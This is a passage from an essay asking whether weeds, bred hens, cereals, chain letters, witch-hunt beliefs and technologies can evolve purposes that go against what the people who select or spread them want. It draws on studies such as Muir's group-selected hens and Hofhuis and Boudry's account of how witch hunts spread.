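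A genome can show that something selected upright plants, but not that weeders did, because upright plants might also do better in a crowded paddy, where light comes from above. Other evidence favours weeders. Green stems don't help a plant reach the light, and the resemblance to rice appears in seedlings, when people weed. The date also fits. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* notes that around that time the Yangtze region had a fast-growing population and a new, quick-ripening rice that allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively.

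The same article reports that ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but that the mimic has never become widespread in the country's main rice region, the southern Mississippi valley. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American growers use machines, so nobody walks through the field looking for plants that stick out. Perhaps too few mimics ever reached America. But American growers dislike the weed as much as Chinese growers do, so a difference in what people want is unlikely to be the reason.

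Herbicides kill weeds however they look, so spraying should favour weeds that survive by some means other than mimicry. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which covers 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 countries, reports several mutations that protect the weed by changing the molecule that a herbicide attacks. If spraying has replaced hand weeding, the resemblance to rice might fade, though *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* lists this as an open question.

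The test used for poodles and mice gives a clear result for barnyard grass. Farmers wanted none of it, or at least wanted it to be easy to spot. If we ask instead what would help the plant get copied, we predict that it will look like rice at the age when people weed, and it does. On Millikan's definition, the green stems have a selected purpose, because earlier plants with green stems survived when people mistook them for rice. Nobody wants the stems to be mistaken for rice, so a selected purpose can go against what the people doing the selecting want.

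But Boudry and Friederich can answer that their claim never covered barnyard grass, because nobody controls a weed's reproduction. Farmed hens are harder for them to exclude, because breeders decide which birds reproduce.

### Four hens in a cage

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. An invented example shows how breeders can go wrong when they try to get more eggs in the obvious way, by breeding from the hens that lay most.

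Suppose four hens share a cage, and a peaceful hen lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 240, but she injures and frightens her cage-mates, which reduces each one's output by 30 eggs.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs from each aggressive hen | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Eggs from the whole cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 800 |
| 1 | 240 | 170 | 750 |
| 2 | 210 | 140 | 700 |
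| 3 | 180 | 110 | 650 |
| 4 | 150 | – | 600 |

In every mixed cage, an aggressive hen lays 70 more eggs than a peaceful one. A breeder who keeps the hen that lays the most eggs in each of these cages will always pick an aggressive bird, and after enough generations every cage will produce 600 eggs instead of 800. A breeder who keeps the hens from the most productive cage will get peaceful birds and 800 eggs. Both breeders want more eggs and both count them, but the first relies on a proxy, because a hen's own egg count leaves out how much she reduces the other hens' laying.

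The geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out the general rule in the 1960s. A gene can affect how much both its bearer and the bearer's companions produce. In the example, aggression adds 40 eggs to the hen's own count and takes 90 from the combined count of her three cage-mates, so each aggressive hen lowers the cage's total by 50. When a gene raises its bearer's output but lowers that of its companions, breeding from the most productive individuals can lower the output of the whole flock.

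A breeder can select the best cages only if some cages produce more eggs than others. If every cage had exactly one aggressive hen, every cage would produce 750 eggs. Housing relatives together makes egg production differ between cages, because aggressive hens tend to have aggressive sisters.

### Muir's experiment

The geneticist William Muir tried this with real hens, starting in 1982. He put the daughters of each cock in a shared cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He left their beaks untrimmed, although the egg industry usually trims them to limit the damage from pecking.

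The share of hens that died within the year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Yearly output per hen, counting all the hens that started the year, rose from 91 eggs to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 days to 348, while the daily rate of laying rose by only about 30%. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

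These figures don't by themselves show that selecting whole cages of hens works better than selecting individual hens. Muir's comparison line was unselected and lived in single-bird cages, where 9.1% of the hens died. He did not include a line bred from individually selected hens. He also had no unselected hens in shared cages, so it is hard to rule out that something else about the cages improved over the years.

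Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a later comparison that largely fills the gap. It used three lines from the same commercial stock. The first was Muir's group-selected line. The second was an unselected line, which preserved the stock roughly as it had been at the start. The third was a fresh sample of the company's hens, taken after the company had spent about twenty more years breeding for individual output.

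The company's hens laid the most eggs when each hen had her own cage, but the group-selected hens laid the most in cages of twelve. Two decades of breeding for more eggs had made the company's hens more likely to kill one another than their ancestors were. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the company's hens in the shared cages had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 20% of the group-selected ones.

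The researchers left the lights bright and the beaks untrimmed to see the full extent of the pecking. Commercial producers dim the lights and trim beaks, and their losses are much lower. The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary egg farm, but the fact that producers go to some trouble to suppress the pecking is good evidence that they don't want it.

The company tested its hens in single-bird cages, where there was nobody to peck, so aggression can't have helped a hen get selected by getting rivals out of the way. More likely, some of the genes that raise a hen's own laying also make her more aggressive, or aggression increased because nothing in the test counted against it. Either way, the pecking is more like the potatoes' accidental poison than the green stems of barnyard grass.

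### Changing only who shares a cage

An experiment with Japanese quail separates the breeder's aim from the birds' living arrangements even more clearly. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) bred two lines for body weight at 43 days. They kept both lines sixteen to a cage, gave them the same feed, and ranked the birds by the same statistical method. Birds in one line shared a cage with half-siblings, while those in the other lived with birds from other families.

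The line housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, while the other gained only 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero. Fewer birds died when housed with relatives, 6.6% compared with 8.5%. The breeders wanted heavy quail in both cases. But the method scored each bird partly on its relatives' weights, so when relatives lived together, a family whose members injured one another lowered its own score.

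The biologist William Hamilton devised a rule for when this should work. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* (Biernaskie, 2022) applies it to plants, but it covers hens too. Selection favours a trait that reduces its bearer's reproduction by *c* and increases its neighbours' by *b* if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *r* measures how far neighbours share the genes for the trait. In the invented cage, being peaceful means a hen lays 40 fewer eggs and her cage-mates lay 90 more, so *r* has to be above about 0.44. It is 0 for unrelated hens and 0.5 for full sisters. If full sisters shared cages, a breeder could pick the best individual layers from the whole flock and slowly get peaceful birds, although the top layer within any mixed cage would still be aggressive.

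Biologists argue about how often selection between groups matters in nature. That dispute doesn't affect Muir's hens, because he chose the groups himself.

### Tall and short cereals

Cereal plants in a field are in much the same position as hens in a cage. A tall plant gets more light and shades its neighbours. If all the plants are tall, none gains an advantage, and each has put resources into its stem that could have gone into grain. R. Ford Denison, who calls his evolutionary approach to crops Darwinian agriculture, makes this argument in The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Red Queen Breeding*. Short plants generally lost to tall ones in the wild, so natural selection produced tall cereals. In the Green Revolution of the 1960s, breeders of wheat and rice chose short plants instead, and the new varieties roughly doubled yields.

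Biernaskie notes that taller, leafier rice plants easily outcompete dwarf varieties in a mixed field, although the dwarfs yield more grain when grown by themselves. A farmer who sowed a mixture and saved seed from the whole harvest would therefore lose the higher-yielding dwarfs, because the tall plants would contribute more of the seed each year.

Traditional cereals share features with both the hens and the weeds. People controlled the cereals' reproduction, as they did the hens', by deciding what to sow. But tallness spread the way traits spread in the weeds, through its own effect on copying. Tall plants took light from their neighbours and so left more grain in the harvest, even though tallness reduced the yield that farmers wanted. This seems to me a real but modest exception to the view that selfishness adds nothing to an account of a domesticated species. It is modest because tall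 straw was useful for thatch and fodder, and because short plants would not have had the same advantage before modern fertilisers.

The way farmers measured yield also affected which plants they considered best. According to *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars*, people for most of history measured yield as seeds harvested per seed sown, a ratio that was between four and seven in Europe in the 1770s. By that measure, the best plant is a tall, branching one that takes space from its neighbours. When land became scarce, people began to measure grain per area instead, and the best plant became one that doesn't crowd its neighbours.

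There is less evidence for deliberately selecting whole plots of cereals than for selecting whole cages of hens. In *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026) grew eight to ten plots each of oats and barley per generation in Estonia, and took all the seed for the next generation from the plot with the most protein. After eight generations, both crops yielded more than in their first season in the field and grew less root. Compared with commercial varieties grown nearby, though, only the barley had gained. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the gains specifically to group selection, because they had no line from the same crosses with plots chosen at random.

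### What the copying question adds

A defender of the redundancy claim can explain all these results without mentioning purposes. Weeders wanted to spare the rice and could not always tell it from barnyard grass. The egg company judged hens one at a time and then housed them together. Farmers saved seed from a mixed harvest, and tall plants had contributed more than their share of it.

These explanations are correct, and they don't require a weed or a hen to want anything. But they rely on much more than people's preferences. The farmers' tough-eared wheat at least suited them, whereas here a forecast based only on what people wanted would have gotten the direction of change wrong. The explanations work because they identify the selection criterion, which was looking like rice, laying well alone, or filling the seed bag.

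Asking "what would help this plant get copied?" is a quick way to find that criterion. Someone who asks which seedlings a weeder will miss can fairly easily predict that barnyard grass will turn green and upright, which nobody could learn from farmers' opinions of it. Denison uses the question in reverse, asking before he tries to improve a crop why natural selection hasn't already produced the improvement. Weiner (2019) argues similarly in *Looking in the wrong direction for higher yielding crop genotypes* that breeders have a chance of improving on evolution when what is good for the single plant conflicts with what is good for the field. They are unlikely to do so when the same trait is good for both, as with most responses to the physical environment.

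Denison's example is a maize with an added bacterial gene, which reportedly yielded 6% more than ordinary maize in drought. Its leaves grew more slowly early in the season, which left water in the soil for the critical weeks later. A single wild plant that did this would lose the water to its neighbours, but a whole field of such plants can benefit.

He also suggests that asking the question saves time. Breeders took 60 years to halve the size of maize tassels, which shade the leaves below, because it happened only as a side effect of breeding for yield. The rice breeder Peter Jennings doubled rice's potential yield in a few years by concentrating on traits where the individual plant's advantage conflicts with the field's yield. The comparison is suggestive, but the crops and traits were different, and Vain and colleagues say that breeders shortened cereals mainly to stop heavily fertilised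 plants from falling over. The theory may therefore explain why short cereals succeeded, even if breeders made little use of it.

The question can also mislead. Asking it about hens tested alone gives no reason to expect pecking, unless you already know that laying and aggression are linked.

Words that imply purpose go further than the question does, and they don't seem to add anything. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) reports that barnyard grass learned to camouflage itself "in order to evade" eradication, and quotes Longjiang Fan, who led the research, calling the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication". Both descriptions suggest that the weed will survive attempts to remove it. Only Fan's gives us a reason to look at how people remove it, and so to expect green stems where they weed by hand and resistant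 plants where they spray.

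## Chain letters and witch beliefs

People also copy ideas, mostly without a plan like a breeder's. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and beliefs are replicators, and coined the word "meme" for anything people pass on by imitation. A meme becomes common if it leads people to repeat it, usually by being useful or enjoyable, as when a recipe spreads because the soup is good. But Dawkins thought a cultural trait could also have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

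In *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), a historian and a philosopher, separate two claims in this suggestion. The first is that a custom can become well suited to some end although nobody planned it. Many researchers accept this, but they usually look for a benefit to people, such as when a ritual helps a group stick together. Far fewer accept the second claim, that the end may be only the custom's own spread.

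Dennett became the best-known defender of the idea. When something looks designed, he asks who benefits from the design, and he allows that the beneficiary may not be a person. He compares memes with the lancet fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may swallow the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without understanding it. Dennett (2018) argues in *Comment on Boudry* that a meme could evolve just as mindlessly to spread in ways that harm the people who hold it. The comparison makes this conceivable, but showing that it happens requires evidence about actual ideas.

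### Millikan's challenge

Millikan's definition of a selected purpose covers words and customs as well as stripes and ears, but she doubted that ideas often have purposes of their own. People choose what to imitate, using minds that natural selection shaped and that pursue their own ends. They sometimes pick up something useless or harmful, but in a 2004 passage quoted by Dennett, she saw no reason to expect such mishaps to systematically produce memes with purposes unlike "those either of the genes or of the psyche".

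In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) use the name "Millikan's challenge" for the question of how a cultural item can acquire a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who hold it. They accept that talk of selfish memes is vacuous unless somebody can answer this question. Boudry and Friederich later asked the same question about spaniels. Boudry thinks that some ideas, unlike spaniels, do have such purposes.

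Boudry and Hofhuis reject the view that every idea is a selfish agent, which Boudry calls "panmemetics". In a passage reproduced in *Panmemetics?* (2019), he associates it with the psychologist Susan Blackmore and contrasts it with Dennett's later view that people gradually domesticated many of their memes as they became more reflective about them. Calling the soup recipe selfish adds little, as was true of calling the poodle's genes selfish.

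Dennett agrees that the meme's point of view is often nearly useless for modern culture. His example is E=mc², which physicists repeat because it is good physics. He adds that physics doesn't explain why this equation appears on T-shirts while Newton's F=ma does not, since most people who wear the equation have only a vague idea of what it means. But Einstein's fame and people's wish to look clever might explain the T-shirts, and both are facts about people. In *The Case for Memetics*, Stewart-Williams defends the approach but estimates that perhaps 95% of research on cultural evolution can do without it.

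Boudry and Hofhuis also reject the more moderate answer that any biologically harmful custom is a parasite, because it includes too much. Contraception, for example, counts as biologically harmful because people who use it have fewer children. But they use it because they want fewer children, so it serves their purposes well.

Boudry and Hofhuis hold that certain systems of false belief are cultural parasites, which cultural selection has shaped to spread at the expense of the people who hold them. False beliefs are a sensible place to look for such parasites. A person who wants to protect her children will act against that wish only if she is wrong about what protects them, and a false belief can lead her to make the same mistake every day. In a 2017 draft of *Parasites of the mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis called this approach "the only way" to understand such beliefs properly. The 2018 abstract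 makes the more defensible claim that it can be fruitful.

### Paper chain letters

The simplest candidates for ideas with purposes of their own are texts that include instructions to copy them. Between 1980 and 1995, the physicist Charles Bennett collected 33 versions of a chain letter that promised luck to people who passed it on and misfortune to people who didn't. People photocopied the letter until it was too faint to read, and then somebody retyped it, making new mistakes. The 33 versions have 15 titles and give 25 different names for the original author.

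Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, built a family tree of the letters with a method they also used on mammal DNA. They measured how similar two letters were with a program that compresses files by removing repetition. Suppose each letter shrinks to 1,000 units on its own. Compressed together, the two take up 2,000 units if they have nothing in common, but only about 1,000 if they are identical, because the program stores shared text once. If they take up 1,250 units, the separate total of 2,000 is 60% larger than the joint file, so the letters count as 60% related.

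The resulting tree is almost perfect, in that letters that share a change nearly always belong to the same branch. Bennett and colleagues also used it to compare how often different parts of the text changed. Unfamiliar names, such as Carlo Dadditt, changed the most. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain changed less. The parts a letter needs to stay in circulation did not change at all. Bennett and colleagues compare these parts to the active site of an enzyme, which hardly changes over evolutionary time because an enzyme stops working if its active site is damaged.

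Two processes could explain why the instruction to make copies stayed stable. Typists may have left it out as readily as they misspelled names, in which case the letters without it stopped at the next reader and never reached a collector. Or typists may have copied it more carefully because it is the point of the letter. The surviving letters would look the same either way, so they can't show how much of the stability is due to selection.

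Chain letters can spread even if most readers dislike them. One that circulated on Facebook told readers to post it in ten places within ten minutes, and threatened them with the ghost of a dead girl if they broke the chain. If each post reaches one new reader, the letter keeps spreading as long as slightly more than one reader in ten obeys, even if the rest find it silly and delete it. The wording of such a letter is therefore best predicted by what frightens the most anxious tenth of its readers, and the average reader's taste hardly matters.

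The threat in such a letter has a selected purpose in Millikan's sense if earlier copies spread because the threat frightened people into copying them. Few recipients want the threat to have this effect. The writer of the first version presumably did want people to copy it, so the purpose may have begun as a prankster's. Either way, we can explain the spread by saying that frightened people pass on threats, without attributing a goal to the letter. The copying question is still useful because it directs attention to the few people who keep passing the letter on.

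### Copying instructions on Facebook

Collectors of paper letters rarely see the versions that failed, but Facebook keeps records of nearly everything. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) traced over 460 million copies of 4,087 texts that users posted between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no button for sharing a friend's update at the time, so people copied the text, pasted it into their own update and sometimes edited it.

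One of these texts began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and told readers to post it for the rest of the day if they agreed. Users copied one early wording more than 470,000 times. Across all versions of the text, 11% of copies contained a new change, a mutation rate of 0.11, and the rest were exact.

Some wordings of a text became vastly more popular than others. It is tempting to conclude that they were better at spreading, but Adamic and colleagues show that much of the inequality would arise anyway. They used a model called the Yule process, in which:

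1. There is one copy of a text at the start.
2. Every existing copy has the same chance of producing another.
3. A fixed share of new copies, μ, contain a change and so begin a new version.

No version has an advantage in this model, but one that appears early soon has many copies, each of which can produce more, while most later versions stay rare. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality. It is 0 if all versions are equally common and close to 1 if one version has nearly all the copies. For small mutation rates μ, the model predicts a coefficient of about (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), or 0.80 when μ is 0.11. Among 876 texts that spread mostly between friends, the measured coefficient fell as the mutation rate rose (a correlation of −0.97), almost exactly as the model predicts. Adamic and colleagues infer that most changes of wording did not affect how well a text spread.

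Some phrases do seem to have helped. For each phrase, Adamic and colleagues compared versions of the same text with and without it. These are some of the largest differences.

| Phrase | Average copies, compared with versions lacking the phrase |
|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 times as many |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 |
| "status for at least" | 1.99 |

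Another common pattern was the taunt that 95% of readers won't copy a text but the admirable 5% will. Versions that used it averaged 10.98 copies each, compared with 7.05 for versions in general. In 102 of the 144 texts where it occurred, the person who introduced it had already used it in another text or had a friend who had. So people apparently carried the taunt from one text to another, much as bacteria pass on a gene for antibiotic resistance.

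These numbers don't show how much including a copying instruction helps a text spread. Adamic and colleagues found their texts by searching for words such as "copy" and "repost", so nearly every version contained an instruction and the ratios compare different ways of phrasing it. The ratios are also simple averages, which don't adjust for other influences. An older wording has had more time to collect copies, which matters a great deal in the Yule process, and Facebook's choice of which posts to show people may have mattered too. A fairer test would give similar groups of people the same text with and without the instruction.

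The instructions also often served the people who posted them. Someone who cares about health care wants friends to repeat the message, and "paste if you agree" is a reasonable way to get them to. The content also closely followed people's opinions. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative, the people who posted the health care version averaged −0.87. Those who posted a version complaining that "Obamacare rations their healthcare" averaged 0.96. A joke about people who can't afford beer appealed to both sides, and its posters averaged 0.22. What people wanted to say is therefore enough to explain why most of these texts spread. The ghost stories and taunts are better candidates for parasites, but they do little harm beyond taking a few seconds to read and perhaps spoiling a night's sleep.

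### How one witch trial led to many

Witch persecution did much more harm. European authorities killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft between about 1430 and 1750. Fear of harmful magic is far older than that, but in the fifteenth century people in the western Alps combined it with other fears in what historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft:

- **The pact.** The Devil seduces people, mostly women, and gives them the power to cause disease, kill livestock and ruin harvests.
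- **The sabbat.** Witches meet at night to worship him, so every witch has seen others.
- **Flight.** They travel to these meetings through the air, so the others may live far away.
- **An exceptional crime.** Witches work in secret, so courts may ignore the usual limits on torture.

Hofhuis and Boudry describe how these beliefs worked together. After a hailstorm or the sudden death of some cattle, villagers suspected a neighbour who already had a reputation for magic. If the court tortured her, she would probably confess. The judges then asked whom she had seen at the sabbat and continued the torture until she gave names. The court could then do the same to the people she had named. Nautilus' *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral* adds that courts took the naming of other witches as evidence that a suspect was a witch herself.

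A hunt grows if each trial leads to more than one further trial on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from a suspect, but in the hunts around Trier, in western Germany, one suspect named 60. Suppose a court arrests one in ten of the people named. If every suspect gives 20 names, a single trial leads to two more in the first round and 16 in the fourth. With 60 names each, the fourth round has 1,296. Real hunts could not keep growing at this rate, because suspects often named the same people and towns had limited populations. But the example shows why beliefs about the size of the sabbat, the witches' night-time gathering, could matter so much. In the province of Holland, where people imagined the sabbat, if at all, as a local dance with a few witches, hunts rarely went beyond a few executions.

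The Trier persecutions peaked around 1590, after years of bad weather. A boy said he had been to the sabbat and told the authorities whom he had seen there. Panic followed, and courts accepted weaker and weaker evidence. The authorities burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

News sheets, sermons and chronicles reported these events across Europe, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote an influential book on how to prosecute witches. Authorities elsewhere began to believe in large sabbats, listen to child witnesses and convict on little proof. Massive hunts followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg. But Trier itself never again allowed a hunt on that scale, and its city records from a few decades later describe its own hunt with anguish.

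Hofhuis and Boudry think that this happened repeatedly. Beliefs about witches varied from place to place, and most led to a small trial or none, which few people outside the area heard about. Any belief that happened to produce a larger hunt became famous along with the hunt, and officials in other towns adopted it. Over several rounds, the beliefs became better at producing large hunts, although nobody intended this. An earlier example is Wiesensteig, where reports of a sabbat attended by dozens of witches led to 62 executions in 1562 and encouraged large hunts elsewhere.

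### Whether anyone benefited

The anthropologist Marvin Harris found the system of witch persecution "too well designed" to be an accident and looked for the people it served. He thought the rich had given the poor a scapegoat. Other scholars proposed that churchmen were crushing dissent, that men were keeping women subordinate, that city elites were disciplining the countryside, that courts wanted their victims' money, or that communities were relieving their tensions.

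Hofhuis and Boudry report that specialists have largely abandoned all of these as general explanations. In the surviving documents, persecutors warn one another about witches and discuss how to stop them, and they seem to have been truly afraid. The accusations don't fit a hidden plan either. Women often made them, about a quarter of the victims were men, and members of the elite accused one another. Trials were expensive, and prosecutors rarely received the victims' property. Large hunts also left communities more divided.

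Hofhuis and Boudry reject cultural group selection as an explanation for similar reasons. In that theory, a custom spreads because groups with it do better than groups without it. But large witch hunts rarely happened twice in the same place, and they weakened the places where they happened.

The remaining interest is the one the persecutors stated, which was to be safe from witches. They believed that a secret army was attacking their crops and children, and anyone fighting a real conspiracy asks its captured members who else belongs to it. This interest therefore explains the questions about accomplices rather well. It doesn't explain unlimited torture or weak standards of proof, because people who want to catch witches don't want to burn innocent neighbours while the guilty go free. A method that makes nearly everyone confess doesn't separate the guilty from the innocent, but it does produce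 many more trials. On this point, the actual trials look more like what would multiply the hunts than like what the persecutors wanted.

A defender of the redundancy claim could reply that persecutors thought torture was reliable. Many probably did, and since there were no real witches, no investigation could show them that they had the wrong person. People tend to drop a method when they can see that it doesn't get them what they want, but a method they can't check may last for other reasons, such as the attention it attracts. This is a good reason to look for cultural parasites among false beliefs, as Boudry and Hofhuis do.

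Some people did try to design a witch hunt. The friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to prosecute witches as he had. Belief in the sabbat did more than any other belief to multiply trials, yet Kramer mentions it only in passing, and a long lull in persecution followed his book. Historians have suggested that the book's scholarly format left no room for the sabbat, or that Kramer, who hated women, disliked stories in which men attended too. Hofhuis and Boudry suspect that he didn't realise how useful it would be. If they are right, the most effective part of witch beliefs did not come from their most determined promoter.

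The philosopher Mary Midgley used witch hunts as an example against memes. She thought that memes explain nothing about the hunts, and that we have to study what people feared and intended. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that this study must come first, and it takes up most of their paper. They also warn that beliefs have no real interests and that people are not puppets. They add an account of why certain beliefs accumulated, and one can state it entirely in terms of frightened people, famous trials and imitation.

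Their case is weakest where they dismiss chance, arguing that the beliefs were too well adapted to have spread by luck. The Facebook texts show that versions can differ hugely in popularity even when none has an advantage, and nobody has counted the variants of witch belief as Adamic and colleagues counted wordings. Trier's hunt, and the beliefs behind it, might have become famous partly because Trier was a staunchly Catholic city with an important university. Hofhuis has since expanded the argument into a book, *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting*.

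### Competition between churches

In *Witch Trials*, the economists Leeson and Russ (2017) offer a rival explanation in which churches did benefit from the trials. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers across much of Europe. Ordinary people already feared witches and wanted protection, so, they argue, a church could advertise its power over the Devil by prosecuting suspected witches. Where one church dominated, as in Spain and Italy, it had no need to advertise and could persecute its religious rivals directly.

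To test this, they collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They used 424 battles in the wars of religion as a proxy for competition, because nobody has good figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place. Trials and battles became much more common after about 1550 and declined sharply around 1650, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire.

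Leeson and Russ then compared countries decade by decade from 1500 to 1699. Each additional battle was associated with about 8% more people tried. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of Europe, the figure fell to about 3% but remained statistically significant. They also found no clear relation between battles and trials in earlier decades. Such a relation would have suggested that something else was driving both.

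But battles explain only a small part of the variation in the number of people tried (on a logarithmic scale), about 6% in the simplest analysis. Some individual countries are also surprising.

| Country | Battles | People tried for witchcraft |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 104 | 16,474 |
| England | 65 | 1,197 |
| France | 64 | 4,159 |
| Netherlands | 54 | 369 |
| Scotland | 32 | 3,563 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 9,796 |

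Switzerland had the second-highest number of people tried for witchcraft but almost no battles, while the Netherlands had many battles but few trials. Leeson and Russ could plausibly reply that Swiss churches competed fiercely without fighting, but then battles would be a poor measure of competition. Hofhuis and Boudry can explain at least part of the low number of Dutch trials, because people in Holland imagined small sabbats.

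Other economists have blamed the weather or weak governments for witch trials. The Economist's *Toil and trouble* describes Emily Oster's finding that trials were more frequent in cold periods, and Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama's finding that French regions had fewer trials as the state became better at raising taxes. Leeson and Russ find no statistically clear effect of weather in their larger collection of trials, though they acknowledge that historical weather data are poor.

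Some of the evidence against a hidden agenda doesn't count against the theory that churches prosecuted witches to advertise. Hofhuis and Boudry point out that Catholics often prosecuted Catholics, which would be odd if the aim were to destroy Protestants. But Leeson and Russ expect a church to prosecute its own members, since it is showing that it can protect them. They also cite historians who found such motives in particular places. In Livonia, on the Baltic, the Lutheran superintendent Hermann Samson began a campaign against witches to keep people from returning to Catholicism.

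Trier's witch hunts are harder to explain as advertising. Protestants used them to discredit the city as a den of sinners where the Devil was at home, so the hunts seem to have helped the other side. The trials also reached the president of the university, and a church protecting its reputation would have had good reason to stop before then.

A single event can fit both theories. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches, because Bamberg and Würzburg were already doing so. Leeson and Russ interpret this as competition with Catholic neighbours. Hofhuis and Boudry could equally read it as one town adopting what it had heard about a large hunt in another.

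The two theories also explain partly different things. Competition between churches can explain why officials prosecuted witches in certain places and decades. It doesn't explain why people came to believe in large sabbats and distant accomplices, since a church could have advertised with trials of solitary witches who had never been to a sabbat. Selection among beliefs, if it happened, would explain that. Both theories may be true, with competition creating the demand for trials and the beliefs determining how far each hunt went.

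### Copying ideas or rebuilding them

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more basic objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). One person's idea may cause another person to have a very similar idea without the second being a copy of the first. When one person's laugh sets off another's, for example, the second laugh resembles the first but isn't copied from it, because the second person already knew how to laugh.

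Sperber thinks much of culture works this way. People hear part of a story and rebuild the rest from what they already know, fear or find easy to remember. If they all rebuild it in similar ways, the story stays stable even though each retelling is a poor copy. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) calls this tendency cultural attraction and describes selection as only one of the ways culture changes, operating under certain circumstances. If attraction explains a belief's form, we should study human minds and can ignore what is good for the meme.

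Chain letters show signs of both copying and rebuilding. Photocopies and pasted text are copies in the strictest sense, and most people who passed on the health care message did not rebuild anything. But in one branch of the paper letters, a typist's slip turned "lost his life" into "lost his wife", and "before his death" also became "before her death". Bennett and colleagues compare this with a pair of mutations that are harmless only when they occur together. Sperber could say that a typist understood the sentence and repaired it. His view also fits the finding that unfamiliar names changed the most, since nobody can rebuild a name like Carlo Dadditt from general knowledge. In *Memes Online*, Simmons, Adamic and Adar found frequent changes even in text that users had put in quotation marks.

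Witch beliefs passed through many more minds than chain letters did, and people reworked them heavily along the way. Villagers combined what they heard with local folklore, and the fear of harmful magic occurs in so many unconnected societies that it can't all come from a common source. But interrogators took their questions from written manuals, which are easy to copy accurately, and tortured people until the answers fitted. A woman in Bamberg could describe the same sabbat as a woman in Trier because both had answered the same sort of question.

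Francisco Gil-White thinks both supporters and critics of memes care too much about copying. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, he accuses the supporters of stretching the word "replication" and the critics of treating perfect copying as essential, and says both are "chasing a mirage". Lewontin's conditions for selection require only resemblance, so it would be enough if towns that heard about large sabbats tended to believe in large ones.

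That reply shows that selection is possible, but Sperber's objection is also about whether selection explains the beliefs. If every town exaggerated the sabbat because people find a vast secret meeting more frightening than a small one, differences between towns would soon disappear, leaving little for selection to act on. Holland is a problem for the idea that every town exaggerated, because people there had heard of the sabbat but kept their version of it small.

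### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Some beliefs about witches made no difference to the size of a hunt, such as that the Devil had a goat's hoof, felt cold to the touch or cast no shadow. These details are about as eerie as a crowded sabbat, but they don't lead a court to more suspects. The explanations differ on which details should spread, so historians could test them by comparing what people in each town believed before and after they heard about a famous hunt.

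| If this explains the beliefs | Details that should spread best |
|---|---|
| Selection for larger hunts | Those that lead courts to more suspects, even if other details are just as frightening |
| Human psychology | The most frightening or memorable, whether or not they lead to suspects |
| Chance | Any detail that people connected with a famous hunt |

If competition between churches was the main cause of witch trials, two towns with the same beliefs should have had very different numbers of trials when only one had a rival church nearby.

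How the persecutions ended might also help decide between these explanations. Hofhuis and Boudry compare their decline to that of a disease that kills its hosts too quickly. The enormous hunts of the early seventeenth century provoked resistance and better criticism of the courts, and hunts became milder from the 1630s. They describe communities as "inoculated" after one devastating outbreak. This is persuasive for Trier, but they offer it after the fact, and they would probably have had an explanation if the hunts had continued. A proper test would compare neighbouring towns. If towns that had suffered a large hunt stopped prosecuting witches well before those that had not, that would support inoculation. Leeson and Russ's explanation would gain support if trials ended at about the same time in both, soon after the Peace of Westphalia removed the reason to compete for territory.

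## Keyboards, weapons and market competition

Technologies seem closer to spaniels than to witch beliefs, because people buy a car or a typewriter on purpose, usually knowing roughly what it will do for them, and engineers design the next model to sell better. But people complain about having to own things they never wanted, such as a second car, and governments build weapons they say they would rather nobody had. If a technology can spread against the wishes of the people who adopt it, perhaps it has a purpose that isn't theirs.

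### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, who helped to found *Wired* magazine, makes the most ambitious claim of this kind. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he recalls noticing in his youth that "bossy" technologies such as the car got people to serve them by building freeways, drive-in theatres and fast-food restaurants. He later came to see all technology as a single system, which he calls the technium, in which tools depend on one another. Making a hammer requires a saw to cut the handle, for example, and making a saw requires a hammer to pound the blade. Kelly thinks large systems of this sort often behave like a very primitive organism. An email network, for instance, cuts a message into pieces, sends them by whatever routes are free, and resends any that are lost.

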